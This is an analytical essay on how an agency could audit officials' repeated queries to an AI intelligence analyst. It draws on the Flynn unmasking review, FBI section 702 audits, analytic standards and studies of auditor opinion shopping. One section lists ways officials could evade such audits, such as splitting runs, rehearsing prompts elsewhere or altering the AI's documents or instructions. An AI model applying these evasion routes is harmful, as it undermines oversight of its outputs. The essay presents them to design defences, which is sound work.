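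After the 2016 election, Republicans accused Obama administration officials of unmasking people around Donald Trump for political reasons. In May 2020 the acting director of national intelligence, Richard Grenell, released a list of officials connected with requests that had revealed the name of Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser. The list included Joe Biden, who was about to run against Trump. Senator Rand Paul said Biden had been "caught red-handed", according to The Blaze.

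That month the attorney general, William Barr, ordered a review by John Bash, a federal prosecutor in Texas. Bash finished in September and found no wrongdoing, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here’s The DOJ Report Finding That Obama Officials Didn’t Improperly Unmask Gen*. In his report, he writes that intelligence professionals preparing for briefings made almost all the requests that revealed members of Trump's transition team. He found only one such request by a senior official, and too little evidence to conclude that its purpose was improper.

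The log recorded who asked for a name and when, but that didn't show who wanted it. A briefer might request a name in case a senior official asked about it. The official would then be linked to a request they hadn't made and might not know about. An AI analyst's log could mislead people in the same way if it listed an official as wanting an answer merely because an analyst expected the official to need it.

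The records were even weaker evidence of motive. Bash wrote that it was "not clear to me from the face of the report" why the senior official who requested the name needed it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US attorney said Flynn’s name was not masked before leak*. He also had testimony and a briefer's recollections, but these conflicted on another point. He warned that officials could misuse such information in ways that would be hard to detect. His finding therefore means only that he lacked proof of a bad motive.

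According to the Washington Examiner, Bash said that Flynn's name had not been masked before the leak about him to the press. The list of unmasking requests therefore could not identify the leaker, although many people had suspected that unmasking led to such leaks.

The list also lacked a basis for comparison, because it covered only requests about one man and didn't show how often the same officials asked for names in an ordinary month. Paul treated the presence of a name on the list as proof of motive. Someone could draw the same conclusion from five runs of the same question in an AI analyst's log, unless the log also showed how often other offices repeat a question.

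The officials on the list waited months after the accusations for any public correction. The press reported Bash's conclusions late in 2020, but his 52-page report was classified top secret, and the public saw it only after BuzzFeed News obtained it through a freedom of information request.

### Naming a topic, an office or a person

A pattern audit can avoid accusing anyone if it reports its findings by topic. For example, it could report, without naming any office, that offices asked about the gang four times on average and that the answers they used were 12 points higher than their first answers. The agency could respond by averaging repeated runs, printing run counts or explaining uncertainty better. It could not use the finding to discipline anyone, and if one office had caused the whole shift, the remedies would burden the others too.

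A finding about an office allows a more specific remedy, such as requiring that office to commit to its wording before it sees an answer. The finding also casts suspicion on everyone who works there. Each person in an office of 200 comes under little suspicion, but in an office of three the finding comes close to naming them.

A finding about one requester is an accusation, even if the reviewer calls it a "pattern" and says nothing about intent. It rests on better evidence than a judgment about a single request, because the reviewer has seen the order of the questions and what the requester did with the answers. But Paul's reaction in 2020 shows how readily others infer a motive that the record doesn't state. Pattern auditing therefore avoids accusing requesters only as long as its findings are about topics or large offices.

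The section 702 audits show that an agency can expose violations and deal with the people involved without naming them in public. The lawyers reported violations to the court and Congress, and the public learned what had gone wrong in the campaign-donor search but not who ran it. The FBI dealt with individuals internally. Between June 2023 and November 2024, it considered more than 800 matters, found negligence in six and sent one employee's case to the Inspection Division as possible intentional or reckless misconduct.

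### Graded responses

An agency could match its response to the strength of the evidence.

| Response | What triggers it | Who sees the requester's name |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the run count | Nothing; every answer that an office uses carries one | Nobody beyond those who already know who asked |
| Ask for an explanation | An unusual pattern of repeats, or a paper that leaves out its run count | The requester and whoever sends the reviewer's question |
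| Refer to an investigator | Evidence of deception or pressure, apart from the repeated questions | The investigator, in confidence |

The agency can print a run count without accusing any office if it does so on every answer. If it printed counts only for offices it suspected, readers would take the count as a sign of guilt. Readers also need to know how many runs are normal, so "Fourth run; offices usually make two or three on questions like this" is fairer than "fourth run". The count should come with the reason for each repeat, so that an office that asked again because of two new reports doesn't look the same as one that gave no reason.

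The next step is to ask for an explanation. FBI auditors do this by email, copy in a lawyer, and often need only a missing approval form or a clarification. The auditor should ask about the record ("Which new information led to the third run?") rather than the motive ("Why did you want a higher number?"). An email is a tolerable burden if the alarm is false. A satisfactory answer should close the matter, and the agency should keep the explanation out of the requester's personnel file.

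A reviewer should refer someone to an investigator only if there is evidence of something worse than repetition. It is easier to prove that someone falsified or evaded the log than to prove which answer they hoped for. In one of the FBI's negligence cases, an employee labelled a search about an American as a search about someone else to see the results without writing a justification. The search itself met the legal test, but the employee had evaded the record-keeping. With an AI analyst, comparable evidence would be a false reason for repeating a question, a deleted run or an order to a junior analyst to submit the question under another name.

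The FBI's penalties for negligence rise with each incident in a two-year period. The first brings suspended access and retraining, the second adds a period when a lawyer must approve every search, and the third leads to a full review of the person's record. Suspension is a poor penalty for misusing an AI analyst, since a policy office without access to intelligence may make worse decisions. An office that repeatedly fails to report how many times it ran a query could instead receive only the average of 20 runs, so that it can't choose among answers.

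### Does logging deter honest questions?

Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general they worried about the fall in searches, because staff might be missing signs of a threat. They spoke of "audit fatigue", and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". However, none of the interviewees who run searches said they were personally reluctant to do so; they had heard about the fear of running searches from others.

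The totals don't show whether deterrence worked either. The new software default is the obvious cause of the drop between 2021 and 2022. The 90% drop between 2023 and 2024 looks more like deterrence, because by then the default had been in place for two years and the FBI had just introduced penalties. But approved batch jobs, each of which can contain many searches, also fell from 62 to 13. The bureau stopped staff from reaching section 702 data through one of its main search systems, Congress banned most searches for purely criminal evidence, and an unknown number of searches went unlogged. Searches then rose by a third in 2025, which would be surprising if fear were still growing. Neither the FBI, the lawyers nor the inspector general had analysed the causes.

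The log may not have caused the fear, even if the fear was real. The complaints were about forms, approvals, duplicate reviews and discipline. Two groups of auditors could question the same employee about the same search, and some staff waited months to learn whether they faced a penalty. The government's fact sheet says that staff involved in violations lose access immediately, but the Justice Department OIG found that suspension was not automatic and that officials sometimes waived it for a typing error. Staff who believed they would lose access immediately would have good reason to be cautious.

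Since June 2023, one mid-sized FBI office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every section 702 search, including searches that have nothing to do with Americans. Its lawyers did not find this an unreasonable burden, and agents welcomed the "top cover", a record that would protect them if someone later questioned a search. A record of good reasons could also protect a careful official who asks an AI analyst the same question five times. This is one office's own account, though, and it doesn't show whether its staff searched less.

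Just Security proposes having courts approve searches about Americans so that agents are not excessively cautious. An agent with a weak case would be refused but not penalized afterwards. Using the same approach for an AI analyst would mean approving each question in advance, which would bring back the judgment of single requests that a pattern audit is meant to avoid.

An agency that introduced run counts could test which queries the counts deter. It could start with half its offices, chosen at random, and compare how often each half asked follow-up questions after new evidence arrived. A fall in unexplained repeats would be welcome, but a fall in repeats prompted by new reports would mean the audit was discouraging honest work.

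### Could the logs serve a purge?

The unmasking case gives more reason to fear misuse by leaders than the section 702 audits do. In an election year, a political appointee chose which records to release, and the president's likely opponent was among the people named. The release was damaging even though the records were genuine.

A vindictive leader could learn much more from an AI analyst's log than from a list of unmasking requests. The log would record which analysts had asked for the strongest case against the president's policy, how often and in what words. An official looking for disloyalty could present five such exercises in devil's advocacy as sabotage. Analysts who had seen the dismissals over Tren de Aragua in 2025 might stop making such requests.

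The law on FBI searches bars political appointees from helping to approve searches about politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects, and the inspector general found no violations. A similar rule could keep appointees from seeing the names behind a pattern audit, but its protection would depend on how it defined a political appointee. The ban on approving searches did not apply to Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director in 2025, because the FBI appointed him to a career post even though he was not a career employee of the bureau.

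Pseudonyms would offer some protection if the key were held by someone the agency's leaders can't command. The agency could also destroy the key after a few years and keep the runs. A later inquiry could still count the runs, but it would find it much harder to identify who had asked, even if that person had done something seriously wrong.

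## Can fixed procedures and pattern audits still be manipulated?

Officials who know how a safeguard works can look for ways around it. A fixed procedure controls what each answer contains but not which answer an office keeps. Auditors can look for this selection in the pattern of requests, but only where the log records it. The evidence on these weaknesses comes from the American analytic standards, calculations with the invented gang example, and studies of companies that search for lenient auditors.

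### Twenty answers that all obey the rules

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets standards that agencies must apply "in each analytic product". A product should explain how likely its main judgments are, describe its sources and assess plausible alternative explanations. Suppose an agency turns these standards into a fixed procedure for its AI analyst. Software rejects any answer unless it gives a probability, lists its sources and discusses one alternative explanation.

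The policy office now submits Monday's question, whether the foreign government directs the gang, 20 times in the same words. As before, the answers average 20% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the lowest will be about 5% and the highest about 35%. All 20 pass the check. The office puts the 35% in its briefing paper, along with the sources and the alternative explanation. Only about 3% of runs come out that high, but someone who checks the paper against the rules will find nothing missing.

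The office can also select answers by anything the procedure leaves open. For example, the procedure requires an alternative explanation but not the strongest one. Suppose each answer discusses one of four alternatives, all equally common, and the office prefers the weakest. About five of the 20 answers will contain it, and the highest probability among those five averages 29%. The office can pick the answer with the 35%, and it is fairly sure to find one with the weakest alternative, but these will seldom be the same answer. Extra requirements therefore make selection harder but don't prevent it.

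Vague requirements leave more room for manipulation. According to the National Intelligence University, agencies struggled to apply the 2007 version of the directive because it told analysts to state their confidence without defining the levels. The current version gives a percentage range for each likelihood term but has no such scale for confidence. An office that received several answers could keep the only one that expressed "high confidence" without breaking any rule.

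The directive's requirement to explain changed judgments doesn't reveal the choice either, because it covers only changes from previously published analysis. If nobody published the other 19 answers, whoever publishes the 35% answer can truthfully describe it as initial coverage of the topic.

Fixed procedures do prevent some distortions. Under the directive, "likely" means 55% to 80%, so the office can't use the word for an estimate of 45%. That rule would have limited the kind of shift that Alizadeh and colleagues saw in Claude Code, whose verdicts changed much more than its estimates. The directive also calls both 25% and 35% "unlikely", so a reader who sees only the word is misled very little when the office picks a high run. Picking a high run does more harm when the estimates are near the boundary between two terms. If the answers averaged 50%, which the directive calls "roughly even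 chance", the highest of 20 would be about 65%, and the office's paper could say "likely".

McMahon proposes adding a paragraph on AI to the directive. It would require analysts to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This would help prevent careless copying, but an analyst could still give a good explanation of the 35% answer without mentioning the other 19.

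A line such as "20 runs, median 20%, range 5% to 35%" would correct the paper. Readers given only the number of runs would know to be wary of the 35%, but with this line they can also see how far it is from a typical answer.

### Ways round the audit

**Several people can split repeated requests among themselves.** If five colleagues each submit the same question twice, a count by requester shows only two runs per person. The log contains all ten, so a reviewer who groups runs by question should find them, though checking doubtful matches would take some time. An agency could also show requesters any earlier answers to the same question before they run it again. This would save honest colleagues some work, but it would also reveal what other offices are asking.

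**Staff can make requests outside the logged system.** FBI staff, for example, ran searches with a tool that didn't log them. If an office cites an outside answer, a reader can notice that it has no run number. It is harder to catch an office that tests wordings on another AI system and then submits the best one to the AI analyst. The log would show a single run, and probably only a colleague would know about the earlier tests.

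Rehearsal helps less if the two systems use different models, because most prompts that worked on one model in Thomas and colleagues' experiment failed on the next. An agency can block outside AI tools on the networks where staff handle secret documents, but staff would lose some useful tools and could still rehearse a general question on a phone.

**A person who controls the AI analyst's documents, standing instructions or model can change its answer before anyone asks the question.** If an administrator removed the reports that cast doubt on the government's role, every office would get a higher estimate of the likelihood that the government was involved the first time it ran the question, and a reviewer looking for repeated requests would find none.

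A log with fields for instructions and model version would show when either changed. Missing documents are harder to spot, because a log of what the AI analyst used doesn't list documents it could no longer find. An analyst who knows the subject might notice that a familiar report has disappeared.

One remedy is to keep a set of test questions and run each one 20 times after every change. If answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the old and new averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a shift of more than 5 points on one question would stand out. Fifty test questions would take 1,000 runs per change. Someone would also have to judge which shifts were justified, since new reports should change some answers.

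**Requesters who know the threshold can stay below it.** If the reviewer looks only at questions run four or more times, an office can run its question three times. The highest of three answers to the gang question averages about 27%, compared with 35% for the highest of 20, so the threshold still limits what the office gains from luck. It does much less to stop an office that needs only three attempts to find a favourable wording.

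The log would show all three runs, and an unusual number of questions with exactly three might expose the office. The reviewer could also read a random tenth of the questions below the threshold. If an office used this trick on 20 questions, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them, although three runs on one question would be weak evidence. Keeping the threshold secret until after the review would also work, but careful officials might then ask fewer questions because they wouldn't know how many would attract attention.

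**An official can run the procedure once, get an unwelcome answer, and ignore it.** The log will look like ordinary use. Only someone who also sees the official's paper or speech can notice that the result was left out, as a newspaper did after Trump's proclamation about Tren de Aragua.

No audit can make officials accept an answer, and they are entitled to disagree with intelligence. But an agency can require anyone who attributes a judgment to its AI analyst to cite a run number. In Rovner's model, officials press for favourable intelligence because it gives them public credibility, and they lose that credibility if they have to argue without the agency's name.

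An agency should look for such gaps before it relies on an audit. McMahon suggests a "pre-mortem" for AI tools, in which one committee imagines how analysts will use a tool and another works out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure. The exercise would also suit a pattern audit, especially if the second committee included people who write briefing papers under pressure.

### Four remedies that need no finding about intent

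Suppose the office finds a wording of Monday's question that adds a hint but no new evidence and raises the average answer from 20% to 30%. The office runs this wording 20 times and keeps the highest answer, which is 45% on average. The remedies below would affect its paper differently.

| Remedy | What the paper shows, on average | Effect on honest exploration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | None |
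| One registered wording, run once | 30% if the office writes it, 20% if a neutral drafter does | The office can't repair a bad question without registering again |
| Average of 20 runs | 30% | A little delay |
| Disclosure of all runs | 45%, beside a median of 30% and a range of 15% to 45% | Officials may avoid testing unpopular ideas |
| Independent re-run with new wording, averaged over 20 runs | 45%, beside a re-run average of 20% | None until the office wants to use an answer |

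**Registered wording** is preregistration for a single question. A strict version would forbid running the question before its wording is registered. That would be a loss, because an official may notice only after reading an answer that "the government" could mean the leadership or a single ministry.

A looser version lets the office explore first and then register the wording of the request whose answer it will cite. But by then the office knows which wording produces 30%, so this works only if someone who hasn't seen the exploratory answers writes the final wording. That person needs to know the subject and be available at short notice, which makes this version harder to arrange than it first appears.

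Pooling answers from several runs removes most of the luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of the hint. An average can also hide a disagreement that readers need to know about. Suppose half the runs believe a defector's story and give 35%, while the other half reject it and give 5%. The average is 20%, which no run gave, and readers who see only that figure won't learn that the answer depends on whether the defector is believed. The paper should report the spread and the main reason for it.

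A pooled number also needs a written argument to accompany it. Twenty runs produce 20 different arguments, and an office free to choose among them could print the most alarming one beside the average. The agency can prevent this with a simple rule, such as always printing the argument from the run closest to the median. The main drawback is the extra computing, though the runs can take place at the same time.

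**Mandatory disclosure** lets the office ask whatever it likes and cite any answer, but it protects readers by showing them what the office left out. Readers won't read 20 full answers, so the server should print one line with the count, median and range, and keep the full answers for the reviewer.

Honest exploration can distort that line. An official who tells the AI analyst to assume that every denial by the foreign government is false might get an answer of 70%, which would widen the range even though nobody believes the assumption. Requesters should be able to label such a run as hypothetical, but only before they see the answer. Otherwise, they could remove unwelcome answers from the count by relabeling them. The printed line should also omit names, so that officials aren't afraid to ask for the best case against their own leader's policy.

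An independent re-run starts from the claim in the paper, not from the office's request. If the paper says that "the government" directs the gang, the person repeating the work asks about the government, even if the office asked only about "elements of" it. This catches a swapped question, as well as wording that the office rehearsed elsewhere, because the new drafter never uses that wording.

The drafter should finish before seeing the office's runs. A gap between the results doesn't prove that the office picked a favorable run, since an honest office that ran the question once could easily get 30% when the average is 20%. But readers would have both numbers. The re-run takes staff time and can delay a paper. It also gives the same slanted result if someone has tampered with the documents or standing instructions. A second model with separately chosen documents would offer some protection,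 but the two models might disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering.

### The precedent of opinion shopping

If an auditor objects to a company's accounts, the company can similarly look for another who won't, which regulators call opinion shopping. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* (DeFond, Zhang and Zhao, 2018) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, defined the practice in 1988 as searching for an auditor who will support an accounting treatment that suits the company, even if it makes the accounts less reliable.

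American rules let companies change auditors but require them to disclose the change. The law firm Cooley's guide *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* says that a company must report a change within four business days and state whether it had any disagreements with the old auditor. The company must also ask the old auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter with the report. If the old auditor won't write one, the company must disclose that too.

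Companies must also disclose certain consultations with the new auditor during the two years before the change. Many have nothing to report. In a 2008 filing reproduced by PLI, a legal training organisation, a company that had just hired PricewaterhouseCoopers stated that it had not consulted the firm beforehand. A related standard, PCAOB's *AS 6105*, covers accountants whom a company asks for a second opinion. They should consult the company's existing accountant, who may reveal that the company disputes their advice or that they reached a different conclusion. (The PCAOB oversees the auditors of American public companies.)

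DeFond and colleagues tested whether shopping still succeeds under these rules. They studied 1,809 auditor changes at 1,528 American companies between 2004 and 2015, comparing the three years before each change with the three years after. They looked for cases where managers had chosen to change an accounting estimate in a way that raised reported profit. For example, a company can assume that its equipment will last longer, which lowers the equipment cost it records each year.

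These profit-raising changes in estimates appeared in 2.0% of company-years before a new auditor arrived and 4.1% afterwards. Other changes in estimates, which gave managers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, hardly became more common. Companies that made the profit-raising changes after switching auditors were also more likely to have to correct overstated profits later. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new auditors knowingly went along or simply knew too little about the company to object. An AI analyst that keeps no memory between sessions similarly lacks background knowledge.

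Reported disputes with the old auditor identified shoppers better than disclosed consultations did. Profit-raising changes were more common after a switch when the company had reported a dispute, but disclosed consultations didn't predict them. DeFond and colleagues point out that the old auditor checks what a company says about disagreements, while both the company and the new auditor have reasons to keep a consultation quiet. That may explain the difference, but consultations were disclosed in only about 140 company-years, or 2% of the sample, which is too few to test the point well.

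The study shows that disclosure rules didn't end opinion shopping, but it can't show how much they prevented because it covers only years when they already applied. For an AI analyst, this suggests that the server should count the runs, because a requester who has to report their own discarded answers has the same reason to keep quiet as a company that consulted a new auditor.

Companies can also shop for audit opinions without changing firms. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* examines changes of the partner in charge of an audit. It describes how Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off the Enron account under pressure from Enron's managers because he had questioned some of Enron's accounting. Andersen remained the auditor, so a rule about changes of firm would not have applied. A run count would likewise not show that someone had changed the AI analyst's instructions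 but kept its name.

Shopping for a favorable audit opinion seems to be easier when a company has several auditors to choose from. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* found that companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls mainly where audit firms competed strongly. By analogy, agency staff with five approved models have more chances to get the answer they want than staff with only one. The run count should therefore be a total across all the models.

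Some opinion shopping may be justified. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*, which used 30,333 company-years of American data, found lower audit quality at companies that had switched audit firms to get a better opinion. But *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* found that companies that avoided a warning about their survival by moving to another office of the same firm reported higher-quality earnings than companies that hadn't shopped. They also tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, so they may have been escaping an auditor who was too pessimistic. Similarly, an official may ask an AI analyst again because the first answer was wrong.

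This makes it risky to treat opinion shopping as misconduct. In an American Accounting Association summary, the researcher Choi says regulators could use his team's statistical model to identify companies that changed auditors after opinion shopping. The team inferred shopping when a company's decision to keep or change its auditor fitted the pattern of avoiding a bad opinion. A company with a good reason to switch could fit the same pattern, so the model is better for choosing which accounts to check than for deciding whom to punish.

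### Combining the remedies

A summary line written by the server guards against the simplest abuse, which is running a question many times and keeping the best answer. If the agency groups runs by question and includes runs on every model, the line also guards against spreading requests over several people. Because the line appears on every answer, people can't avoid it by keeping their requests below a threshold. The line works better with a fixed procedure that requires a probability in every answer, because the server needs those probabilities to print a median or a range.

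The summary line can't expose a slanted wording that an office rehearsed elsewhere and ran once, but an independent re-run can. Re-running every question would take too much work, so an agency could reserve re-runs for papers that go to senior officials. If 100 such papers a year each relied on the AI analyst for one main judgment, 20 runs per paper would total 2,000, and someone would have to draft 100 neutral questions. Officials could still explore as much as they liked, since the re-run would begin only when they wanted to use an answer.

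When there is no time for a re-run, the agency could require the average of 20 runs on a wording drafted and registered by someone outside the office. Both measures are needed, because averaging reduces the effect of chance but doesn't stop the office from putting hints in the wording. Together they restrict the office more than a re-run does, because the average replaces the office's chosen answer, while a re-run only adds another number beside it.

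Detecting changes to the system requires the test questions and a record of who approved each change. This is the weakest part of the combination, because someone could remove a few documents on one subject without affecting the test results if none of the questions covered that subject. The summary line would then show one run or 20 similar ones, and a re-run on the altered system would agree with them.
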